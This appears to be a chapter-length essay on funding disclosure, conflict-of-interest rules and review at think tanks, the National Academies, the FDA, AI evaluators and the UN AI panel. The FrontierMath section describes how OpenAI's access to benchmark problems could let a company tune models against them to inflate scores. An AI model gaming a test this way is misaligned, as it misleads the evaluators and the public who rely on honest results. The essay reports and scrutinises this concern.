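Brookings had published donor lists for years when the New York Times examined its relationships with companies in 2016. Lipton and Williams, who reported the story, learned what Brookings had offered its donors from thousands of pages of internal memos and correspondence.

Lennar, the home builder, gave Brookings $400,000 from 2010 onward while pursuing its $8 billion San Francisco redevelopment. Brookings named the project one of three "transformative investments" in the country and later appointed the Lennar executive in charge of it as an unpaid nonresident senior fellow. JPMorgan Chase gave Brookings $15.5 million, mostly for a joint project on helping cities trade internationally. In a 2014 memo, Brookings counted more than 100 media stories from the project's events, 90% of which mentioned the bank.

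In *New York Times Allegations and Response*, Brookings' president, Talbott (2016), called the investigation tendentious and denied that donors determined what scholars studied or concluded. He said Brookings had selected Lennar's project on merit from many applications. But he conceded that Brookings should have found an independent way to validate the selection, that some wording in its 2014 agreement with Lennar was inappropriate, and that it should have disclosed Lennar's funding at events where its scholars appeared with company executives. Brookings did not renew the executive's fellowship. It had tightened its policies in 2015, before the reporters showed it the documents.

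The Times also reported that some of Lennar's money came from its solar energy division while Brookings' cities program was publishing research on rooftop solar power. Talbott replied that the division had made only one gift, $50,000 in general support for a different program, and that the solar researchers had not known about it. A public list linking each gift to a program would have let anyone check which program the money supported before the article appeared. Detailed disclosure can protect a research group from mistaken suspicion as well as expose a real conflict of interest.

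Even exact amounts would not have shown what Brookings promised donors in return. Outside tax lawyers concluded that Brookings had reported the payments from Lennar, JPMorgan and Hitachi appropriately on its Form 990, but the form does not cover what a donor expects. Publishing the grant agreements would reveal more, including the terms that protect Brookings scholars' control over their research.

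Disclosure can also be part of what a donor is buying. Talbott said Brookings highlighted JPMorgan's name in project materials to make clear that the bank was a donor. Readers who see the bank's name in a news story learn about the funding, and the mention also associates the bank with Brookings' reputation.

Brookings decided around that time to stop accepting anonymous gifts from corporations and their foundations. It still lets some individuals and other foundations give anonymously. Nine anonymous sources gave it a total of just under $4 million in 2023, according to the Quincy Institute.

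### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, with hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which produces it, kept nearly all of the problems private so that companies could not train their models on them. Readers therefore had to trust Epoch's account of who had seen the problems.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned these problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not receive it in time. The announcement reported that leading models scored below 2%, but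 it did not disclose that one of the companies being tested had paid for the benchmark.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had scored about 25% on Epoch's benchmark. By then Epoch had received permission to disclose OpenAI's support, and a new version of its paper thanked the company for it. The new version did not explain that OpenAI owned problems in the benchmark and could see the answers.

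In January 2025 a contractor on the project published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was involved. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, The Decoder reported. Some readers argued that contributors who worried about AI might have refused to help if they had known.

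Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was or what it could see. Fortune (2025) reported that he apologized and said Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch later said that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name OpenAI. Epoch had told only some of them. The contract therefore does not explain why many contributors heard nothing about industry funding.

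OpenAI's access raised doubts about the o3 score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. But even without training on them, a company could test many versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, which might make the model look better at mathematics in general than it was. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not check this.

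A set of problems that OpenAI had never seen would have provided a check. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that one already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then clarified in a statement that it was finalizing 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging muddled and objected that OpenAI would still own the questions and have access to them. Withholding the solutions makes cheating harder, but a determined company could pay mathematicians to work them out.

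Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements proactively. It later acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. It committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. Epoch's page on the benchmark's hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (updated June 2026), discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

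Epoch's list of funders and clients, as of November 2026, gives dates and usually exact amounts for donations of $70,000 or more. For clients, it describes the work but gives no amounts, and it may leave out engagements under $30,000. OpenAI appears three times, for the development of FrontierMath, a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data, and work on a related set of open problems. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic are also on the list. The list also discloses that Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

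A reader can therefore see that Epoch works for several competing AI companies but not how much it depends on any of them. These companies have a more direct interest in Epoch's test results than most of its donors do, so the amounts they pay would be especially useful to know. Epoch could publish ranges if its contracts forbid exact figures.

### Campaign groups and donor privacy

Campaign groups often reveal much less about their funders. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that campaigns for AI safeguards, gives money to three super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but must name their donors. When the donor is a 501(c)(4), the public record may show only its name and not the people who funded it.

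In April 2026 Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on the condition that none be used to influence federal elections, so the money sent to the super PACs must have come from others. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly by covering other costs, leaving more of the unnamed donors' money for elections.

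Groups closer to the AI industry also keep donors secret. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, names all of its donors. But it funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't name its donors. Transformer believes Build American AI almost certainly has other donors. Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, keeps its donors private too. When Transformer published its article, Public First Action was the only one of these three 501(c)(4)s giving money to super PACs. Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its first AI policy issue.

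Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the super PACs, said the group's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard".

Court rulings support donor privacy more strongly than custom does. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court let the NAACP withhold its membership list from the state because members whose names had become known had lost jobs and faced threats. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), it struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names, even though the state had promised to keep them confidential. A law making every think tank publish its donors' names would probably face a similar challenge. Donors in AI policy could also face retaliation, for example if an engineer funded a campaign for rules that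 her employer opposes. But some employees are willing to be named, such as Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and gave directly to the super PACs.

This defence of anonymity is weaker for research groups. People who see a campaign advertisement know it is meant to persuade them, and they can judge its argument without knowing who paid, though voters still have good reason to ask who is trying to influence an election. Readers of a study rely on choices they did not see, such as which questions the researchers asked and which results they left out. A research group should therefore at least name any company, government or large donor with a stake in the study. It could protect small donors by setting a disclosure threshold, as Epoch does. Anonymity does little to protect the research, because the group's leaders and fundraisers usually know who the donor is.

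### Why disclosure needs other safeguards

Disclosure helps outsiders look for bias but doesn't remove it. Readers who know that Tagline paid for Larkfield's survey can check whether the questions were slanted or whether Larkfield had other evidence about labels.

The Quincy Institute argues that disclosure also makes think tanks more careful about accepting money, because they know they will have to name the donor. This is plausible, and Larkfield might well refuse Tagline's $200,000 if it had to print the company's name on the survey. But the institute offers no measurements of this, and donors such as JPMorgan may welcome the publicity.

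Openness can put honest groups at a disadvantage. Who Funds You?, a British campaign that rates think tanks' transparency, warns journalists against calling an open organization "industry-funded" while repeating a secretive one's claim to be "independent". It recommends that they always mention when an organization hides its funding. Otherwise Larkfield would look less independent for naming Tagline than a rival that named nobody.

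When Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to it, readers had good reason to doubt o3's score on the benchmark, but they still could not tell whether the score was too high. Someone other than OpenAI had to test the model on problems the company had not seen.

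## Conflict-of-interest statements, recusal and balanced committees

When Larkfield names Tagline as the sponsor of its label survey, readers must decide how far to discount the result. Conflict-of-interest rules apply earlier, by limiting who may do the research. They also cover interests that would not appear on a donor list. A Larkfield researcher who owned $20,000 of Tagline shares would gain from a finding that labels work, even if Tagline had never given Larkfield money. Larkfield could keep her off the project, recuse her from decisions that affect Tagline, or let her take part and tell readers about the shares.

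### How the National Academies choose a committee

The US National Academies rely on volunteers who often earn their living in the field they assess, so the Academies need detailed rules about who may serve. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in 2017 that the Academies had used about 5,500 experts the year before.

Staff collect nominations and propose a committee. Each nominee fills in a confidential form about investments, jobs, consulting, research funding and public statements. The Academies post the names online and take public comments for 20 days. Appointments remain provisional until the committee has discussed its members' interests and its balance, usually at the first meeting. The Academies can remove a member if the form, a public comment or that discussion reveals a conflict.

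The National Academies' current *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars people from serving on a committee if they have a financial interest that its work could affect "directly and predictably". Shares, bonds and patents count as financial interests, but diversified funds and assets worth less than $15,000 do not. Interests held by a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child also count. So do certain current ties to an organization whose financial interests the committee's work could affect in this way, including a job, paid consulting, a board seat or work as its expert witness. Research funding from that organization counts too, unless the researcher won it on merit and can run the study and publish the results freely.

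Suppose the Academies set up a committee to advise Congress on whether to require labels on political messages written by AI. A recommendation in favour would predictably increase Tagline's sales. A social media company might gain or lose a little if labels changed how people used its site, but nobody could say which, so its shares would probably not disqualify anyone. Other candidates might fare as follows:

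| Candidate | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Owns $20,000 of Tagline shares, or has a husband who does | Cannot serve, unless the conflict is unavoidable |
| Owns $10,000 of Tagline shares | Has no financial conflict under the policy |
| Consults for Tagline now, for a fee | Cannot serve, unless the conflict is unavoidable |
| Consulted for Tagline three years ago | Can serve, but the report must mention the work |
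| Sits unpaid on Larkfield Action's board | Can serve, but the report must mention the role, and the committee may need a member with contrasting views |
| Would support labels whatever the evidence showed | Cannot serve |

The Academies treat a conflict as unavoidable if they have found no one else with the necessary expertise who is available and has no conflict. They must then disclose it when the committee forms, on their website and in the report. This exception is useful in a small field, where everyone who has run large experiments on labels might advise Tagline. Its weakness is that the Academies judge for themselves whether they have searched hard enough, and the policy does not require them to publish whom they approached.

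The policy also restricts people who work for a study's sponsor. A scientist at a government laboratory can often serve on a study that the government is paying for, but a senior official who makes policy on the subject cannot.

Under the policy, a finding of conflict is explicitly not a judgment of anyone's character or behaviour. That should make it easier for staff to turn down a respected expert, because they don't have to accuse her of anything.

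### Strong opinions and balance

The Academies treat strong views differently from financial interests. A candidate may hold such views, or be close to a group that has taken a strong position, as long as new evidence could change her mind. If she serves, the Academies may add members who disagree with her. They must also disclose any public statement she made on a central issue in the previous five years, and any job, advisory role or board seat she held in that time with an organization that took a public position on it. One example in the policy is a study of weather forecasting with a member who sat on the board of a nonprofit that had taken a position on funding for weather satellites.

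A tie to a lobbying group leads to disclosure and perhaps the addition of a member with opposing views, whereas a similar tie to a company can lead to exclusion. There are good reasons for the difference. An expert can remove a financial conflict by selling her shares, but she can't dispose of her convictions that way. Excluding everyone with opinions on the subject would also probably leave a committee that knew little about it.

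The distinction is harder to defend when the person works for a lobbying group. A Larkfield Action lobbyist has an opinion on the bill, but she also draws a salary from the group, and her career may depend on the bill. Yet her job would be a conflict under the policy only if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect Larkfield Action's finances. That effect is hard to predict, because donors might give more after a victory or might stop giving because they thought the campaign was over. The lobbyist could therefore pass the financial test and join the committee, although few people would have a stronger reason to want a particular answer.

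Someone also has to decide which views a balanced committee should include. A committee with one supporter and one opponent of labels looks fair, but if both assume that voters notice labels, nobody will ask whether they do. Staff can't easily tell from a form whether a candidate is open to changing her mind. Balance probably does more to get both sides to read a report than to remove its errors.

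### Three disputed reports

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, published a report supporting wider access to pain relief. Opioid abuse was rising at the time. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, nine of the panel's 19 members had financial ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study. The report did not make those ties clear. Joshua Sharfstein, who reviewed it before publication, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that potentially biased studies were a challenge for the whole medical profession, not only the Academies.

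A report on genetically engineered crops led to a more detailed argument in 2016. It largely cleared the crops of causing environmental or safety problems. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor at Tufts University, and Tim Schwab, a researcher at the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, then examined the 20 committee members and found that at least six had financial conflicts, none of which the report disclosed. All six were university researchers, and the conflicts came from research grants or discoveries they could patent. Krimsky and Schwab found no member with significant ties to groups sceptical of the crops. They also noted that Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each reported giving the Academies between $1 million and $5 million.

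The Academies at first defended their "tested and trusted" policies and complained that Krimsky and Schwab had used some definitions of a conflict stricter than the Academies' own. That was true, but the definition greatly affects the count. The Academies had counted 14 relevant conflicts among the 5,500 experts they used in 2016, or about one in 400, while Krimsky and Schwab counted at least six on a single committee.

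The lack of any member with ties to sceptics was a different kind of problem, because the Academies usually address one-sided opinion by balancing the committee. It does not prove that the committee was biased, since even a fair search might have found none if few qualified experts had such ties. Schwab also worked for a group with its own agenda, though anyone could check the grants and patents he and Krimsky cited.

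The National Academies agreed to review their conflict-of-interest rules within a month of defending them. James Hinchman, a senior official, conceded that it might be time for an update. Two changes took effect immediately in 2017. Reports and the drafts sent to reviewers would name committee members with conflicts, who had previously been named only on the Academies' website. Staff would also follow the same reporting rules as committee members. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the Academies were also considering whether to count past ties and change the sums of money that created a conflict.

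Before the full revision took effect in September 2021, the Academies published a report on the cost of drugs that companies sell in oversized vials, which leave patients paying for medicine that nobody uses. Congress requested the study, which cost taxpayers $1.2 million. The committee advised Congress not to make companies refund the cost of the wasted portion. POGO found that at least seven of the 14 members had current or past drug-company ties that the report did not mention. The Academies had disclosed that two others had "unavoidable" conflicts, so most of the committee had some tie to the industry. While serving on the committee, one member was working as an expert witness, at $875 an hour, for Merck, one of the companies selling drugs in oversized doses.

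The 2021 policy would probably have prevented some of this. It disqualifies candidates who currently work as expert witnesses for a company if the committee could directly and predictably affect the company's interests, and its disclosure rules would have shown readers many of the past ties. The five-year disclosure period is longer than the three years Krimsky and Schwab had asked for. They had also wanted to abolish the $10,000 threshold for a conflict, but the threshold for assets is now $15,000, while any income from a company counts.

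POGO considers the new policy too weak. It points out that a member of a committee on drugs could own $14,999 of shares in any number of drug companies. It wants past ties to disqualify people for ten years unless the Academies publicly justify an exception. It also objects to the exemption for research grants awarded on merit, because a doctor who depends on a company's money has a reason to please it even if the grant has no conditions.

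A ten-year ban would exclude many people who know how drug companies make and price their products, and the "unavoidable" exception might then become routine. POGO has a stronger case on the public comment period. The public has 20 days to object to proposed members' conflicts of interest, but usually cannot see them because the Academies publish only short biographies. Nominees have already disclosed their interests privately by then, so publishing the relevant ones would take little extra work.

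Clearer rules would also protect sound reports. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for an international network of academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine the work of a fully competent panel. Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist who helped lead an Academies meeting on trust in science, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that attacking a panel's credibility is one way to avoid accepting its conclusions. Such attacks are weaker if the report already lists the panel members' ties and explains why each member could serve.

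### Which ties predict votes

The Academies' committees work towards consensus, so outsiders can't compare how members with and without conflicts would have decided. That comparison is easier at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because its advisory committees vote on questions such as whether to approve a new drug, and the votes and many of the members' financial interests are on record.

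Genevieve Pham-Kanter used these records in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) to analyse 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare the odds that members with and without financial ties would vote for the company whose drug was under review.

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column below converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that half of the members without ties vote for the company.

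| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the company | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

The result for members with ties to both sides is compatible with no difference. One explanation is that someone who advises several rivals has little to gain from the success of any one. Members who took speaking or other fees from both the company and its competitors were less likely to vote for the company than members with no ties, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* Pham-Kanter, who told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike," warned against counting them as if they were equally harmful.

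The large figure for advisory boards does not prove that serving on one changes votes, because a company may choose advisers who already believe in its drug and would have voted for it anyway. The FDA had also kept some members with conflicts out of the meetings, so the study leaves out people who may have had the largest interests.

A 2009 study that the FDA commissioned and a smaller, earlier one had found no statistically significant link between members' financial ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter argued that she found relationships they had missed because her set of votes was much larger. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed. The link was clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts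 had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies may encourage their supporters to attend, so the money may not have changed anyone's opinion, but either way the committees heard a slanted sample of the public.

The Academies have a similar gap in disclosure. Their drug-cost report relied heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor without mentioning that drug companies partly funded the program he led. POGO wants presenters to disclose their interests as committee members do, and the FDA evidence supports that change.

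If the pattern also held in policy research, a Larkfield researcher who advised only Larkfield Action would be a greater concern than one who advised campaigns for and against the bill. Nobody has tested this, and most people who advise a campaign do so because they agree with it.

### What recusal looks like at the FDA

The FDA reviews conflicts before each advisory committee meeting. Members report their investments, grants and other interests related to the topic, along with those of their spouses and dependent children. If staff find a conflict, they can recuse the member, or grant a waiver if the committee needs the member's expertise or the interest is too small to matter. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings of committees that deal with opioids, held between 2018 and 2025, to which the FDA had invited an average of 29 members. The reviews led to 15 recusals and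 one financial waiver.

The FDA also let members take part seven times despite what it calls an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone at the company. It must publish each financial waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting, but it does not publish permissions for appearance issues. It had also not issued guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it to. Outsiders can therefore count the recusals but cannot check whether staff applied the same standard each time.

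Ties to advocacy groups are often among the less visible conflicts of interest. FDA drug committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative, either of whom may help run a charity that takes money from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the company whose drug was under review had funded the group.

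The FDA treats a committee member's role in an advocacy group as an appearance issue, so recusal is not automatic. Its disclosure form covers these issues under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form and has no explicit question about advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the representatives voted differently, but their study shows how a rule about a member's own finances can miss money that goes to her organization.

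### Recusal at AI safety groups

Apollo Research, an evaluator that charges AI companies for its work, recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in a company from that company's evaluation. The rule clearly applies to an engineer who owns OpenAI shares and would otherwise test an OpenAI model, but less clearly to a manager or director, who can influence every evaluation through budgets and hiring without working on any of them. Apollo does not explain in its published norms who decides what counts as a financial interest.

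In its older public statement, GovAI sets out two levels of recusal. It asks team members and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions to themselves if these could plausibly bias the decision. This second requirement is valuable because a respected colleague can influence a decision without voting on it. GovAI had a clear reason to consider the issue, since its founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while leading work on AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. But the statement does not define "moderate" or "strong", so a reader cannot tell which level applied to him.

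METR promises to disclose remaining conflicts in the report of each assessment, so readers will see them alongside the findings. The public summary of its policy does not specify which interests count as conflicts or when METR would recuse someone.

Of these three public texts, only Apollo's names a financial interest as grounds for recusal. None mentions spouses, former employers, future jobs or ties to lobbying groups, although the organizations' internal rules may cover more.

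Spouses' financial interests matter in a field where many people know one another and some own valuable shares. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, for example, has acknowledged a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. A rule that covered only a person's own shares would miss such an interest. The Academies' policy would count his wife's shares as a conflict if a committee's work could directly and predictably affect their value.

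Former employers are harder to deal with, because the bias could go either way. Someone who left an AI company on good terms may still own its shares and have friends there, while someone who left in protest may expect the worst of it. Tom Cunningham, who reportedly criticized his team at OpenAI before leaving, now works at METR. If he worked on an assessment of OpenAI, the company might suspect him of hostility, but others might value his inside knowledge. The Academies would disclose such a job for five years and let him serve, which seems a reasonable rule for evaluators too.

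A future job may be the most serious omission. A researcher discussing a job at a company has a reason to go easy on its model, and a list of her investments and past employers would not show it. The Academies' policy does not list job talks either, although its general duty to disclose anything that could seriously damage public confidence might cover them. US federal ethics law, which applies to most FDA committee members, is stricter and requires an official negotiating for a job with a company to treat the company's financial interests as her own. Evaluators could adopt the same rule and require staff to report job talks when they begin.

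Recusal can also leave a small group without enough people to do the work. If four of an evaluator's ten researchers own shares in one company, the other six must do every assessment of it. A ban on owning such shares would solve the problem, but employees often cannot sell shares in a private company whenever they like. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, tried a narrower rule by keeping a list of companies whose shares its staff could not trade. Such a rule stops staff from profiting by trading on inside information, but those who already own shares still gain if the price rises.

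AI safety groups could disclose ties to lobbying groups by copying the Academies' rule and listing each author's roles over the past five years in any organization that took a public position on the question. Committee balance would be harder to copy because an evaluator with three people on a project can't include someone from every side, though it could ask a critic to comment on the plan before testing starts.

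### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the opportunities and risks of AI outside the military. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel, whose 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it "fully independent", according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

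Many members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel have other roles in AI. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. The nominees also included employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. Guterres said all of them would serve as individuals, independently of any government, company or institution. A DeepMind employee serving as an individual does not speak for the company but still receives a salary from it. Governments can also be a source of conflict. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

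The United Nations' *FAQ* says that panel members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, which protects it from one source of pressure. But the FAQ does not explain who examines the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a member must step aside.

Part of the reason is political. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel and settled for a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution did not set out how the panel's rules of procedure would be decided. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a meeting of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

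Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the result in July 2026, after the panel's preliminary report appeared. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but didn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

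Critics also questioned the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Under the Academies' rules, this would be a matter of balance rather than a conflict of interest, because a committee can favour the subjects it knows best without anyone gaining financially. The panel could answer the criticism by explaining how it chose its topics and by publishing members' disagreements. Its report noted only that no member endorsed every point.

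The dispute over money sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. His article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

Such an acknowledgement would not by itself show that anyone broke the UN's rule, because the rule requires members to disclose conflicts, not to be free of them. It also would not show that the report was wrong. Readers cannot learn from the FAQ what the UN did about any conflicts it knew of, which is the more important question.

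A tie to a donor is also less direct than a tie to a company. Suppose a panel member's institute depends on a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. Under the Academies' policy, the foundation's support for her research would be a conflict if the panel's work could directly and predictably affect the shares' value, unless she had won the grant on merit and without restrictions. The UN panel makes no rules and recommends no policies, so its defenders could argue that it has no predictable effect on any company's value. But by that reasoning, even the DeepMind employee might have no conflict. A test designed for committees that advise on a particular decision works poorly for a panel that surveys a whole industry.

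Public disclosure would be a better starting point for the UN, and other scientific bodies offer models. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal. The DeepMind employee could then still help write about AI in medicine, for example, but leave comparisons of Google's models with its rivals' to someone else.

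## Independent review and control over publication

A research team with no conflicts of interest can still lose control of its report once the draft is finished. Suppose Larkfield sends the draft report of its labelling experiment to two people for comment. A university statistician asks whether 2,000 volunteers are enough to detect a small effect. The director of Larkfield Action asks the researchers to describe labels as a promising first step. Larkfield could call both of them reviewers, but only the statistician is testing the finding.

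Review becomes control when a reviewer gains from a particular answer and the authors cannot refuse the reviewer's changes. Without that power, a reviewer with a stake in the findings can still be helpful. Tagline, the labelling company, might notice that the experiment used an outdated version of its label. Larkfield could give Tagline two weeks to submit written corrections of factual errors, and let the research director decide what to change. If the contract also let Tagline delete passages or delay the release, the company could use that power to protect its sales.

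### From question to release at the National Academies

The US National Academies let sponsors help define a study's questions but give them no role in writing the report. According to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, staff and board members work with the sponsor on a "statement of task", which lists the questions the study will address, before anyone chooses a committee. The executive committee of the governing board must approve the task, the work plan and the budget. It often changes them, and it occasionally turns down a study it considers badly framed.

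Sponsors keep some influence over the research question once a project is under way. The National Academies make substantive changes to a project only if all of its sponsors agree. A committee that discovers midway that it is studying the wrong question may therefore need the sponsors' permission to change it.

After staff have screened its members for conflicts of interest, the committee collects evidence, mostly at public meetings. Written material from outsiders goes into a file that anyone can examine. The committee then deliberates and drafts in private, and the sponsor cannot have the report until the review is over.

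Independent experts review the draft, and the committee does not know their names. They check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the report answers the whole statement of task without going beyond it, and whether its tone is impartial. The committee must respond to their comments in writing but doesn't have to agree with them. Volunteers called review monitors judge the responses. A monitor can suggest further revisions or recommend approval, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. The sponsor then receives the finished report and cannot suggest changes. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report.

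A monitor from outside the committee keeps it from dismissing a reviewer's damaging comment in one sentence. If a reviewer objected that a study of labels had too few volunteers, the committee could still defend its sample, but it would have to convince the monitor.

Reviewers can do much less about a badly chosen question, because they check the report against the statement of task. Suppose a government agency that has already decided to require labels asks the Academies how large the labels should be. The committee could answer with excellent evidence, and a reviewer who objected that it never examined whether labels work would be asking it to exceed its task. The governing board has a better chance of catching the problem before the study begins. The Academies also promise to avoid sponsors that others may see as advocates for a particular policy, which would probably exclude Larkfield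 Action but not the agency.

Drafts can also change for institutional reasons. The Academies may give extra scrutiny to titles, summaries and recommendations about budgets or laws, and they will consider changing an unfinished report in response to outside events. These checks can catch legal errors or outdated facts, but they could also soften a recommendation that a government sponsor would dislike. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* promises "full autonomy" from sponsors in developing and communicating advice, but outsiders can't compare a draft with the final version, because drafts and review documents stay confidential even after the report is released. This secrecy lets reviewers be blunt, but it also means that readers see little evidence, beyond a list of names, of the bias that review may remove.

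RAND reviews its reports in a similar way but keeps more of the process in-house. Experts from inside or outside RAND who did not work on the project read the draft. RAND's published standards require studies to be objective, independent and balanced, with recommendations that follow from their findings. RAND's research managers, instead of volunteer monitors, oversee the authors' responses. An internal reviewer may know the data better than an outsider would, but may also depend on the same client for her next project.

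RAND's researchers commonly brief clients during a study, and government clients may check a report for classified information before its release. The briefings help make the work useful, but they also let clients object before the conclusions are final. RAND therefore relies more than the Academies do on its authors' willingness to refuse requested changes.

### The cost of waiting until after a vote

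In March 1971 Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it. AEI, the conservative think tank, had studied the project, but its study reached congressional offices only after the vote. Two congressional aides, Paul Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, later recalled that AEI's president, William Baroody, told them the institute did not want to affect the outcome.

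Tax officials had investigated AEI after Baroody advised Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, and a study published just before a close vote might have looked like lobbying. Waiting until after the vote to publish protected the institute from that suspicion. It also protected its authors from any temptation to write for one side, because nobody could use the study to win the vote.

Because of this caution, members of Congress voted without the study. In a statement published by The American Presidency Project, President Nixon called the Senate vote a severe blow to tens of thousands of workers and to American leadership in technology. The airliner's opponents thought it would harm the environment and lose money. Whoever was right, a careful analysis could have helped Congress decide. Holding the study back was not neutral, since a lack of independent evidence helps whichever side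 has the better lobbyists.

Weyrich and Feulner concluded that conservatives needed a think tank whose studies would reach lawmakers before they voted. They founded the Heritage Foundation in 1973 with money from donors including Joseph Coors and Richard Scaife, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Feulner Timeline*, and opened it on Capitol Hill. The story of the late study comes largely from Heritage's own founders, who had a reason to make their older rival look timid. One missed vote is also unlikely to fully explain why they started Heritage. Still, the story shows how a safeguard at one institution can create demand for another that lacks it.

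A research group can avoid both suspicion and irrelevance by setting the release date before it knows the results. If Larkfield announces in January that it will publish the labelling experiment on 1 April, senators will have it before the vote in May, and Larkfield Action cannot ask for a delay without the public noticing. The schedule must leave time for review. If a reviewer finds a serious error in March, Larkfield should postpone the report and explain why.

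### How often sponsors obtain publication rights

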